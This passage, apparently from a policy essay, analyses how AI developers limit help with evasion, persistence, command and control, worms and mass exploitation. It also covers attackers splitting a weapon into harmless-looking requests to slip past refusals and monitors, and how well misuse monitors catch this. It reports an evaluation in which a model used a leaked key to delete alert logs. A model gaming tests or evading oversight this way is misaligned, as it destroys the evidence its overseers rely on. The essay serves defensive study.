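For some classes of flaw, checking for the flaw is nearly the same as exploiting it. Nobody can fully test an authentication bypass without trying to get past the login, or confirm that a leaked key works without using it. A private copy of the system partly solves this problem because a tester can run the real exploit there without harming anyone. The copy can be nearly exact for a smart contract, but a copy of a company's website may lack the filter or unusual setting that determines whether the attack would succeed. In that case, the tester can find out only by testing the live site.

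## Evasion, persistence and remote control as grounds for refusal

If a proof of concept already lets an intruder run commands, a rule that permits proofs of concept can hinder him only after the break-in. Suppose he has used the flaw in the lookup page to run a command on the hospital's file-transfer server. To copy files from it for the next month, he has to avoid detection by the hospital's security software, get his program running again whenever the server restarts, and send it new instructions. These are evasion, persistence, and command and control (C2), the stage 6 features.

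The feature-based line would refuse code for evasion, persistence or remote control. Security professionals have legitimate uses for all three, and so do ordinary software developers, though they need some of the three far more than others.

### Evasion

Security software detects malware in two main ways. File matching compares a program with records of known malware, so an attacker can defeat it by altering the file without changing what the program does. Behaviour monitoring, the main method of endpoint detection and response (EDR), looks at what programs do. For example, a file-transfer server that suddenly opens a command shell may set off an alert even if its files match no known malware. To evade behaviour monitoring, an attacker has to reach their goal through actions that seem normal for that machine, or interfere with the monitor itself.

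In Anthropic's list for Claude Fable 5, "evasion" includes EDR bypass, log tampering, obfuscating and packing code (both ways of disguising it), and "living-off-the-land" (working through programs already on the machine).

Red teams need evasion to test a hospital's EDR product properly. If they run an unaltered copy of a famous attack tool, file matching will probably stop it, and the hospital learns only that the product recognizes well-known tools. Detection engineers, who write the rules that trigger alerts, also need evasion because a rule that catches one version of an attack may miss a slightly different one. They can do part of this work by running an undisguised technique on a test machine and checking whether an alert appears. That shows whether the product detects the technique, but not whether someone who has studied the product could get around it.

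Game makers and sellers of licensed software also scramble or compress their programs, to hinder cheats and copiers, and antivirus products sometimes mistake the result for malware. Copy protection is meant to keep people who already have a program from learning how it works, while malware uses similar techniques to avoid detection by the owner's security software. But a request to obfuscate a program may not show which purpose it serves. Anthropic's list includes obfuscation and packing, with no exception for commercial protection.

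Disguising code may also slow analysts down less than it used to. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. The 262 test files came from 19 privately written programs, and some used software-protection techniques. With four attempts at each challenge, Astra fully solved 99.2% of them, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps a defender who already has a suspicious file, but not a defender whose security software never flagged it.

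A developer could have its model refuse only code meant to evade monitoring, and still allow code protection. Some honest requests would still sound suspicious. A programmer whose harmless installer keeps triggering Microsoft Defender may ask how to stop the warnings, which is also what a malware author wants. The model can explain how to sign the program and report the false alarm to Microsoft, neither of which disguises anything. Administrators who exempt folders from virus scans to keep a database fast can do so in the antivirus product's own settings. Refusing to hide code from monitoring therefore seems workable for most users, although it would deny red teams something they need.

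### Persistence

Persistence usually requires no special technique, because operating systems provide it for everyone. A hospital's file-transfer server must restart by itself after a power cut, so its installer registers it as a service, a program that the operating system starts without anyone logging in. A scheduled task runs the backup every night. The IT department's laptop-management agent starts with each machine and may reinstall itself if an employee deletes it. Some laptops carry anti-theft software in their firmware, the code that runs before the operating system loads, so that the software returns after a thief wipes the disk.

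An intruder can use the same services and scheduled tasks. The intruder's request to a model would differ from an administrator's only in which program starts and whether the machine's owner knows about it, and the request need not mention either. Anthropic counts general IT administration as benign, so its classifiers presumably block a start-up script only when something else in the conversation points to an intrusion, in which case the script itself adds little to the decision.

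Red teams use persistence to test whether a client's clean-up would remove them. Incident responders need much the same knowledge because they have to check every place where an intruder could have set a program to restart. A model that refused to discuss those places would leave the responder worse off than the intruder, because the intruder needs to know only one.

Refusal is more workable for unusual forms of persistence, such as a start-up entry that imitates part of Windows. Anthropic's malware entry covers hardware implants and bootkits, which load before the operating system. But the imitation is suspicious because it is a disguise, so a rule against evasion would already cover it.

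### Command and control

In a typical command-and-control (C2) channel, the program on the compromised machine contacts a server for commands and sends back the results. Device-management agents also get installation instructions from a central server, and remote-support software lets a technician take over a user's computer. Intruders sometimes install an ordinary remote-support product instead of malware because security software may allow it.

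Many C2 channels disguise their traffic as something else and relay it through other machines to hide the server's location, which a help desk rarely needs to do. Anthropic names both features, as "covert channels" and "redirectors". Each has legitimate uses, since anti-censorship tools disguise traffic and large websites relay visitors through intermediate servers. But few legitimate programs outside red-teaming combine them with remote commands that the person at the keyboard never sees.

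Anthropic's prohibition explicitly covers command and control (C2) in general, including C2 servers, and not only covert channels. A classifier that flagged code by its function would also have to block remote-support software. If it flagged vocabulary instead, it would block a student who asks how C2 works and miss an intruder who calls his program a support tool. A rule against remote control that is hidden from the machine's owner would be more workable, but it would again depend on concealment.

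Red teams need command and control (C2) to direct a long engagement, and they have plenty of ready-made tools for it. The free version of Metasploit includes payloads for remote control, and Sliver, an open-source framework from the security company Bishop Fox, lets a team manage many compromised machines at once.

### Why Anthropic treats persistence differently

Anthropic prohibits evasion and command and control (C2) on Fable 5 but puts persistence in the milder category of high-risk dual use. The asymmetry it draws between attackers and defenders doesn't fully explain this difference, since defenders regularly use evasion too.

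Anthropic may treat persistence less strictly than evasion partly because a strict ban on persistence would interfere with ordinary software such as installers, backups and device management. Persistence is also less dangerous alone, because an administrator who checks the list of start-up programs can find an intruder's program unless evasion hides it. These are reasonable grounds for treating the two differently, although Anthropic doesn't give them. They don't justify treating C2 differently from persistence, because C2 has as many ordinary counterparts and is just as visible when undisguised.

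However, one analysis suggests that web shells are a better sign of a dangerous criminal than evasion is, although Anthropic places them in the milder category. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored the risk each one posed. About 84% had sought help with evasion, but the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts did so about equally often. Web shells, which MITRE classifies as a persistence technique, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group.

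Web shells are among the most heavily weighted techniques in the risk score, so some of this association may come from the scoring method. The study compares criminals with one another, whereas a classifier has to separate them from honest users.

Since Fable 5 blocks both categories, the difference mattered mainly for people Anthropic had verified to use its other models. An older Anthropic help page described prohibited uses as "almost always used maliciously" and said that users could not unlock them through the usual Cyber Verification Program application. In early September 2026, Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), still gave C2 infrastructure as an example of blocked use. On a literal reading, a verified red team could get help with an implant that survived a restart but not with the server that would control it.

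The October tiers seem to have removed this problem for red teams. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 multi-stage attack challenges, giving it five attempts at each.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50 | 0 |
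| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.6% of attempts with no safeguards and 68% under Red Team Access, which suggests that the remaining safeguards barely hindered the testers. Help Net Security lists ransomware deployment and the testing of high-risk safety systems among the actions that Anthropic still blocks at that tier, but it does not list evasion or command and control (C2).

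A multi-stage attack usually involves controlling machines remotely, so Anthropic has very likely relaxed the ban on C2 for these users. The results provide less evidence about evasion, because an attack on a simulated network may not require it. Defense Access is meant for defensive work, but its safeguards did not stop four complete attacks.

### How well models evade detection

OpenAI's tests from February 2026 suggest that models could manage a command-and-control (C2) channel before they could avoid triggering an alert. In those tests, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Each scenario had 16 trials, and the model needed only one success to pass.

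The model passed both command-and-control (C2) scenarios. In the basic one, it had to find out which communication channels the network allowed after gaining a foothold. Three earlier OpenAI models had also passed this scenario. In the harder one, which none of the earlier models had passed, it had to work through an intermediate machine over an unreliable connection and then gain more rights on the final target. OpenAI said the attack was fairly simple in concept but difficult to carry out, because the model had to keep testing which channels still worked.

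GPT-5.3-Codex failed the EDR Evasion scenario, which required it to discover the network's detection rules and avoid triggering them. If it set off too many alerts at once, the system locked it out for a while. In its first attempts, the model reached the target data but had caused so many alerts that it could not finish. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model tried similar methods without success.

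This was still a form of evasion, since Anthropic's list includes tampering with logs. But the model succeeded by using a flaw in the test to destroy the evidence, not by going unnoticed. OpenAI also warns that the range lacks the defences and monitoring of a well-protected network, so a pass in a C2 scenario doesn't show that the channel would survive on such a network.

Irregular measures evasion separately by testing whether a model can bypass detection, monitoring and other controls. In February, OpenAI published the scores for the first three models below. The September scores come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

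| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 68% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Astra reached the maximum in the other two categories, but its evasion score was no better than those of much weaker models. One explanation is that evasion is harder to learn by testing and revising. An agent can learn a lot from a crash about why its exploit failed, but a detection product may give no reason for its alert, or may alert a person instead of the agent.

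The test could also explain the plateau. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, and it never failed in the other two categories, so both unsolved challenges must involve evasion. If there are only a few evasion challenges, a score near 50% could mean models always solve some of them and never solve others. The February tests also used a subset of the challenges and different software around some of the models, so small differences between the rows mean little.

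There seems to be no comparable evasion score for a Claude model. The closest figure is Opus 5.5's 68% on CyScenarioBench with Red Team Access. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of that benchmark in February, and Astra averaged 59% in September. Agents have therefore become much better at carrying out whole operations while their evasion scores barely moved. Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Mythos Preview had a similar limit. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the results, the model could attack small company networks from start to finish, but those networks had no active defences and little monitoring.

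A much smaller model can be trained for evasion alone. In 2025 Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank presented one, trained for roughly $1,500, that produced code which Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint missed about 8% of the time. At that rate, someone would need 12 or 13 attempts on average to get one that worked. An attacker who can try only once would probably be detected, but one with his own copy of Defender can discard the failures before his victim sees them.

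Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Benchmark scores for a single model could therefore understate what a determined group can do when it can try repeatedly and test against real security products.

### What a request for evasion reveals

Supporters of evasion as a criterion argue that a request for it reveals something about the user's plans, even if the user says nothing about who they are. A harmless program may start when the computer boots and receive commands from a server, but it seldom needs to hide from security software that the computer's owner chose to install. If this argument is right, checking for evasion could replace some of the identity checks that an authorization rule requires.

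A red team has the same intention, though, with the hospital's consent, so the request doesn't show whether the user has permission.

A request for evasion is stronger evidence that a user is a criminal when fewer honest users make it. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for help with security, 100 of them are criminals, and 84 of the criminals want evasion, the same share as in the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. If 1% of the honest users also want it, that is 99 people, and a request for evasion is slightly more likely to come from an honest user than from a criminal. If only 0.1% do, that is about 10 people, and almost nine in ten requests for evasion come from criminals. Guru and colleagues studied only banned accounts, so their data can't show which case is closer to reality.

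I expect the share of honest requesters to be small among the general public and large among security firms. This supports refusing strangers by default and giving verified red teams access, which is close to what Anthropic now does. It gives less support to refusing everyone, however well the developer knows them.

### What existing frameworks already supply

Critics of all three criteria can object that an attacker could download what the model withholds, since Metasploit and Sliver are free. On this view, a refusal mainly inconveniences honest testers who want to adapt a tool to a client's network.

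This objection is very strong for persistence and C2 code, which is reusable and often works as well in an old version as in a new one. A model that writes another remote-control program adds little to what anyone can already get, though it may save a beginner some setup time.

Evasion is different because a technique becomes less useful once others know about it. Makers of detection products can download the same frameworks as attackers and write rules to recognize them, so an unaltered copy may soon be detected on a well-monitored machine. An attacker needs a version that the hospital's product doesn't recognize this week, and no public framework can reliably provide one. In Guru and colleagues' study, the users of well over half of the accounts sought help disguising code. This suggests that downloads did not fully meet their needs, although some may have found it easier to ask Claude.

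Refusing evasion requests could therefore withhold something that the attacker can't easily download. It may not withhold much now, because the best models still fail about half of Irregular's evasion challenges. But if their evasion scores rise as their exploitation scores have, the refusal will matter more, and so will the access that red teams need to test the same products.

Suppose an AI developer had its model refuse to hide code from a machine's owner but treat persistence and remote control as ordinary programming. A stranger could then get the model to write a service that restarts with the hospital's server and a visible remote-support tool, and could install both after breaking in. The model would refuse to modify them to stop the hospital's endpoint detection and response (EDR) product from raising alerts. That refusal would protect the hospital only if it had an EDR product and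 someone to read the alerts, which many of the small organizations running a file-transfer server do not have.

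## Self-spreading code and mass exploitation as an absolute limit

Far fewer people have a legitimate use for self-propagation, stage 7 of the file-transfer example, than for evasion, persistence or remote control. Anthropic prohibits worms on Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI lists a wormable exploit among the catastrophes its safeguards must prevent. If any rule about exploit code can be absolute, it is probably a ban on code that finds and infects new machines by itself.

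### How a worm grows

An intruder with a stage 4 exploit gains victims only while he keeps attacking, but a worm keeps spreading without him because each infected machine attacks others. Suppose 10,000 file-transfer servers lack the patch and each infected server infects one more every day. One infection becomes 1,024 after ten days and 8,192 after thirteen, though in practice growth slows towards the end as copies reach servers that are already infected.

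An outbreak grows only if each copy infects more than one machine, on average, before someone removes it. If the average is 2, the outbreak keeps doubling. If customers patch 60% of the servers at random, the average falls to 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one machine will reach about five in total, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Patching can therefore stop a worm even when many servers remain exposed, provided the worm depends on a single flaw.

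The author also gives up control. A worm attacks whatever it can reach, so a thief who wants one company's files may shut down a hospital. He can build in an off switch, but it has to work on every copy, including those on machines he can no longer contact.

### Outbreaks since 1988

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, lost control of his worm within hours of releasing it in November 1988. He meant it to spread quietly, but it reinfected machines so often that many stopped working. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 estimated that dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

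Two worms did far more damage in 2017. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. For the damage from NotPetya later that year, they cite the journalist Andy Greenberg's figure of more than $10 billion. Both worms used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

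Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spread through npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages (ready-made code that programmers build into their own software), without needing a software flaw. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys. It used the stolen npm key to log in as the developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published them. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, counted at least 187 infected packages by 16 September. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported more than 500.

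A second version followed in November. If it failed to steal credentials or find a way to send them out, it tried to delete everything in the user's home directory. Unit 42 (2025) linked this version to more than 25,000 malicious GitHub repositories across about 350 users. These counts measure how far the worm spread, but they are a poor guide to how much money its victims lost.

Unit 42 also concluded, with "moderate confidence", that the attacker had used a language model to write one of the scripts in the worm's first version, because the script contained comments and emojis. This is weak evidence, since people write comments and emojis too. It also concerns only one script, so it doesn't show that a model designed the worm or wrote the code that spreads it.

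The outbreaks have continued. Unit 42 attributes two waves in May 2026 to a group called TeamPCP and notes that copycats have made later attacks harder to trace. In August, a variant called ChainDrop infected more than 1,300 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a payload researchers had already documented appeared in four new package releases in September, after a 111-day gap. An old copy may have survived, or someone may have reused the code.

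A central package registry can sometimes remove a worm when its author can't. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes how the worm got into a package from the software company Tensorlake in October 2026. Researchers spotted it about 11 minutes after publication, and npm took it down. But that version could also monitor the GitHub keys it had stolen and, under some conditions, wipe the victim's home directory if someone revoked one during cleanup.

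### Welchia, a worm meant to patch machines

In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that seemed meant to help. It removed an earlier worm, Blaster, and downloaded the Windows patch for the flaw both worms used, according to Kaspersky's *U.S. State Department Blames The Welchia Virus*.

The US Navy had been testing that patch and was about to install it when Welchia arrived. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 of the Navy's PCs nearly stopped. In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), a Navy official said Welchia had acted as "an unintentional denial-of-service attack". In September, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants went down for nine hours, during which the US could not issue visas anywhere in the world. ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reports that officials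 did not name the cause publicly, though a message to embassies said Welchia had turned up in one facility.

The security researcher Nicholas Weaver thought the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms (Weaver (2003), in *Re*, a mailing-list reply). Welchia doesn't prove that every defensive worm would fail, since an author could limit how fast one scans. But its payload was useful and the harm came from the spreading, so a harmless payload does little to make a worm safe. Welchia also overrode the Navy's decision to test the patch first. An organization that wants to patch its own machines quickly can use management software, so it doesn't need a worm.

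Infection Monkey, a free testing tool, is a better example of a good use. It copies itself through an organization's own network to show how far an intruder could get, and reports to a central server. Unlike Welchia, it runs with the owner's permission and within a boundary. Self-propagation therefore has legitimate uses, though few people need to write such a tool.

### Worms in the laboratory

Researchers also build worms to study them. Guan and colleagues tested whether a language model could drive a worm that devises a different attack for each machine, which would undo the advantage defenders get from patching one flaw. They ran their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU).

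On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also used public advisories to exploit three flaws published after the model's training ended. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, mostly because it wrote faulty code, but other copies kept attacking the machines where earlier attempts had failed. The worm spread linearly at first and took about five days to reach half the network.

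The network was an easy target because the researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, and none ran antivirus or EDR. They also gave the worm no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the results as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. Containing the worm still took considerable work, because it sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure. The team enforced the isolation from outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't tamper with it.

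Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect safeguards at AI companies could not stop a worm that runs its own model on the machines it infects. Those safeguards could still make such a worm harder to build. The worm's small model made so many mistakes installing itself on new machines that the researchers wrote tools for the job, and 88% of its attempts to copy itself then succeeded. A criminal without their skills might ask a stronger hosted model to write those tools.

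He may soon have other options. In October 2026 Anthropic published tests in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, directed the spread of a smaller model across eight simulated Android devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the smaller model reached all eight in four of five trials, and that no other open-weight model tested could do this without GLM-5.2's help. The devices had no password protection, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was too large for them. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic estimates small models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though infections would probably take days, not minutes, to double. In AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an outside academic said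 that nobody had independently verified the work and that people using AI to improve their attacks were the bigger threat for now.

### A loop over a list of addresses

An attacker can reach thousands of machines without a worm by putting the exploit in a loop, a few lines of code that run it against each address on a list. At one address a second, the loop would try all 10,000 file-transfer servers in under three hours, while the worm in the earlier calculation would take about two weeks.

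The loop is easier to stop, because it ends when the attacker loses interest or someone shuts down his machine. It also can't reach a server behind a firewall, while a worm already inside the network might. But the damage can be just as widespread. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* describes an attack that began on 8 October 2026, when two accounts added a credential-stealing file, disguised as a security audit, to repositories they had permission to change. Researchers at the security company Socket found the file in tens of thousands of repositories. The attackers had apparently automated the work and targeted every repository they could reach, including some that nobody had touched for a decade. The article doesn't describe any self-replication, yet the attack affected about as many repositories as Shai-Hulud's second version.

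Defenders use the same loops. A hospital group with 3,000 servers has to check all of them for a new flaw, and a penetration tester may have permission to run a real exploit against each one. The addresses are usually in a separate file, so the code looks the same whether they belong to the hospital group or to strangers. A limit on the number of targets would obstruct the hospital group, but a criminal could test the loop on three addresses and later add 10,000 more without changing the code.

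OpenAI and Anthropic treat large-scale scanning differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card lists "high-scale scanning" both among the techniques behind vital defensive work and among its examples of high-risk dual use. Anthropic classes "scanning or enumerating publicly accessible systems" as low-risk dual use for Fable 5 and doesn't mention scale, although its safety margin still blocks many low-risk requests. OpenAI thus treats the size of a scan as a warning sign, while Anthropic is stricter about what follows a scan, since it blocks exploit development even for a single server.

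Anthropic's approach suits the hospital group better if the group only needs to check for a flaw. It is less useful against an attacker who already has a public exploit and wants the model to find targets. OpenAI also argues that the most serious cyber risk is best judged by whole operations or campaigns instead of single actions. That makes sense for loops, because an account that scans the internet, asks for an exploit and then uploads a list of foreign hospitals reveals much more than the loop does.

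### The argument for a rule without exceptions

An exception for honest worm research would require the model to judge who is telling the truth, and models can be deceived. The harm from wrongly helping with an ordinary exploit may be limited to the servers one person attacks, but nobody can predict how far the harm from a worm will spread. A strict rule would turn away few people, and some of them have alternatives. Guan and colleagues ran their worm on an open-weight model, and analysts could still ask for help taking apart a captured worm, since Anthropic classes malware reverse engineering as benign.

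Critics can object that criminals have the same alternatives and can copy Shai-Hulud's code without a model's help. This weakens the case for the rule but doesn't defeat it, because the rule hinders defenders so little that preventing even a little harm would make it worthwhile.

A complete worm is easier to recognize than most weapons because its code gets into machines without their owners' permission, copies itself there and starts the copy, which does the same again. Its parts are harder to recognize. Ordinary deployment software also copies a program to another machine, installs what it needs and starts it, and Shai-Hulud spread by publishing packages, which developers do every day. A rule about program code would also miss the worms in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which spread as text that AI agents read and pass on. OpenAI's phrase "wormable exploit" is too broad, since it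 could cover a reliable exploit for the file-transfer flaw that contains no spreading code. A developer that wants an absolute rule would therefore do better to ban the combination of breaking in, copying and repeating.

Such a rule would cover some of the most destructive attacks on record and a growing share of those on package registries, where Unit 42 now counts self-spreading among the main changes in attackers' methods. It would cover much less of the everyday harm, because the attackers who used Log4Shell and React2Shell on a large scale didn't need self-spreading code, and neither do ransomware groups that buy access to one company at a time or spies who direct AI agents at chosen targets. If this were a developer's only limit, its model could still write, for a stranger, a reliable exploit for the file-transfer server, a payload that encrypts the files, code to hide both from EDR,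 and a loop to run them against all 10,000 servers.

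## Building a weapon through many harmless-looking requests

A ban on a combination of features, such as breaking in, copying and repeating, works only if the whole combination is visible to the model. The other feature-based rules have the same weakness, because a user who wants a weapon can ask for a demonstration and then for a series of improvements, none of which crosses the line by itself.

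### How ordinary improvements add up

Suppose a user has the stage 3 script that opens the calculator on one known build of the file-transfer server. Over a week he asks for four changes.

| Request | Ordinary reason for it | Effect on the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility with other versions | Code should run on more than one machine | It works against more servers |
| Better error handling | A failed run shouldn't cause damage | Fewer crashes alert the owner |
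| Logging | Records make faults easier to trace | He learns which servers he got into |
| A settings file | Users shouldn't have to edit the code | He can change the target and the command |

He now has something close to a stage 4 exploit, and he can replace its payload in seconds. None of his requests mentioned an attack, and the program still opens the calculator unless someone changes the settings.

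A limit on the size of each change doesn't solve the problem. Even if the model refused any change that raised an exploit's reliability by more than 20 percentage points, six changes of 15 points each would take the exploit from 5% to 95% reliability.

Irregular's essay on dual use gives the smaller example of a port scanner, which identifies the services a machine offers over a network. Irregular describes it as "just an enumeration script and a code that connects to a given port". A model that refused to write the scanner but wrote both parts would still give the user nearly everything needed to build it.

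Reliability, remote control and automation are easier to add to a weapon through harmless-looking requests than evasion is, because requests for them rarely stand out from ordinary programming, while requests for evasion more often do.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card lists "Mosaic decomposition risk (under-studied)" among the risks that remain despite its safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to comply fully with low-risk dual-use requests, so an attacker who split a campaign into enough low-risk steps might get "some amount of help", though the card doesn't estimate how much.

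### Deliberate splitting and innocent drift

The same four requests could come from the hospital's tester. She starts with a demonstration, finds that it fails on the hospital's version, fixes that, and then wants a record for her report. She ends up with an attack tool she never planned to build. If she leaves it in a shared folder or publishes it, other people can use it as they could any other exploit.

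A criminal who deliberately splits a task may produce the same code as the tester, but he is hiding his goal. A monitor that looks for hidden goals might catch him, but it should find nothing in the tester's conversation, because she isn't hiding one. She also has no reason to scatter her work, so the whole program is probably in one project where the model can read it. The criminal can keep the parts separate and join them where no developer is watching.

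The two cases call for different responses. The model could tell the tester that her script has become a reliable exploit and suggest she apply for vetted access. An AI developer that identified the criminal would want to close his account.

### Detection within one conversation

Research on split tasks grew partly out of work on combining models. In 2024 Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied how an attacker could combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that strong models would have answered that study's example tasks anyway. The examples therefore couldn't show whether splitting a task got around a refusal.

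More recent studies test whether monitors that score how suspicious a conversation is can recognize a task split across several requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used 582 harmful tasks, each divided into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. An AI model wrote the agent's side of each conversation and simulated its tools. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

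Within that limit, a monitor that judged each of the agent's messages alone flagged 78% of the harmful conversations, so it caught most of the split tasks without context. The same model flagged 94% when it read everything up to the agent's latest action before judging that action.

The monitors did much worse on timing. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful but no later than the step that achieved the user's goal. The best monitor's flags were well timed in 50% of the harmful conversations, and the worst monitor's in 14%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. In the file-transfer example, an early flag might stop the tester when she asks for logging, because of what she might ask for next.

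A 10% false-alarm rate would also be a serious problem in practice, because attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 conversations were harmful, a monitor with these results would catch nine or ten of them and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The benchmark covers general agent tasks rather than exploit development, and Pramod and colleagues warn that it does not measure how the monitors would perform against an intentional adversary.

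### Memory across conversations

A monitor that keeps no memory between conversations can't connect requests made in different ones. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares three ways of judging attacks spread over many sessions, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judges each session alone, one reads the complete log, and one keeps a memory of up to 50 of the most suspicious items.

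The test had 26 attacks, in an original version and a harder one. For the harder version, another AI model reworded sessions that looked suspicious to the single-session judge. The test also included 14 harmless cases chosen to resemble attacks.

| Method | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
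| Complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Memory of suspicious items | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The complete log contained every clue and fitted easily in the model's context window. Reading it all still worked no better than judging sessions separately, apparently because the harmless material made the few messages that mattered hard to pick out. Selecting those messages first worked better, though all three methods missed five of the reworded attacks.

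The test is small, and Azarafrooz, who works at the company Intrinsec AI, proposed the winning method. The single-session judge was also at a disadvantage on the harder version, because the rewording was designed to get past it. The agents in the test did jobs such as customer support and code review, so the results may not apply to exploit code.

Brown and colleagues had reached a similar result a year earlier by keeping a memory of each user's 30 most suspicious requests. They measured the chance that a detector would rate a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Memory raised this chance from 71% to 86% with the larger of two models, but only from 76% to 79% with the smaller one, which they had trained on similar attacks.

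False alarms remained a serious problem. In one test, only 1 in 100 of an attacker's requests was harmful, and the researchers set the detectors to catch 90% of harmful cases. Without memory, 98.5% of the flags were false, compared with 87% with memory. The proposed defence blocks all further requests from a flagged user, so most of the people it cut off would be honest. The data were multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security, which are simpler than a program that changes over several weeks.

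### Strikes and stricter treatment

OpenAI also keeps a record of each account's behaviour. Its GPT-5.3-Codex card describes strikes that accumulate and can lead to expert review. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The owner of an app built on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everybody else.

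Strikes are useful against someone who splits a task badly, because each request that looks harmful adds to their record, but they don't help if no request gets flagged. OpenAI also looks for "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes", but a legitimate tester's requests over a week could fit that description as well as a criminal's. It calls account enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and expects its monitors to flag valuable work. It also warns that false alarms create more reviews and can delay finding real attackers.

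Besides giving Astra a stricter refusal boundary for risky accounts, OpenAI says in its September post on the model's safeguards that it widened the context its monitors read for high-risk users and improved how its safeguards handle information from separate conversations. The post gives no detection rates for split tasks. In connection with tests on self-harm and violence, Astra's system card describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

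A stricter boundary raises the penalty for a single mistake, such as openly asking for ransomware. But OpenAI has to notice something suspicious before imposing it, so a patient attacker with a clean record keeps the default boundary. Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, refusing 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help in OpenAI's tests, against 59% for Sol. That may not help much when an attacker splits a task well, because the task may contain no forbidden request to refuse.

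### What account monitoring can't see

These records are useful only if the requests can be connected to one person. An attacker can spread his work over several accounts, though Brown and colleagues note that each may need a new payment method or identity check, and that switching between accounts can look unusual. They add that Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign partly by banning accounts, even though the attackers had split their work into plausible requests. Account monitoring can therefore work against capable groups, but the case doesn't show how many others go undetected.

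If an attacker uses two companies' models, each company sees only part of the work. The companies could share warnings about suspicious users, but a warning based on harmless-looking requests would be weak grounds for restricting someone's access everywhere. The attacker can also plan the work and join the parts with a model on his own computer. As open-weight models improve, he needs fewer parts from the monitored services.

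Privacy limits monitoring too. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A record of each user's most suspicious requests would be especially sensitive for a security firm, because it could include details of unpatched flaws. If a contract forbids the developer to keep a customer's conversations, the developer can still check each one as it happens but can't compare it with earlier ones. Keeping only a suspicion score would reveal less, but the developer couldn't tell from it whether two pieces of code fit together.

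### A test for the accumulated code

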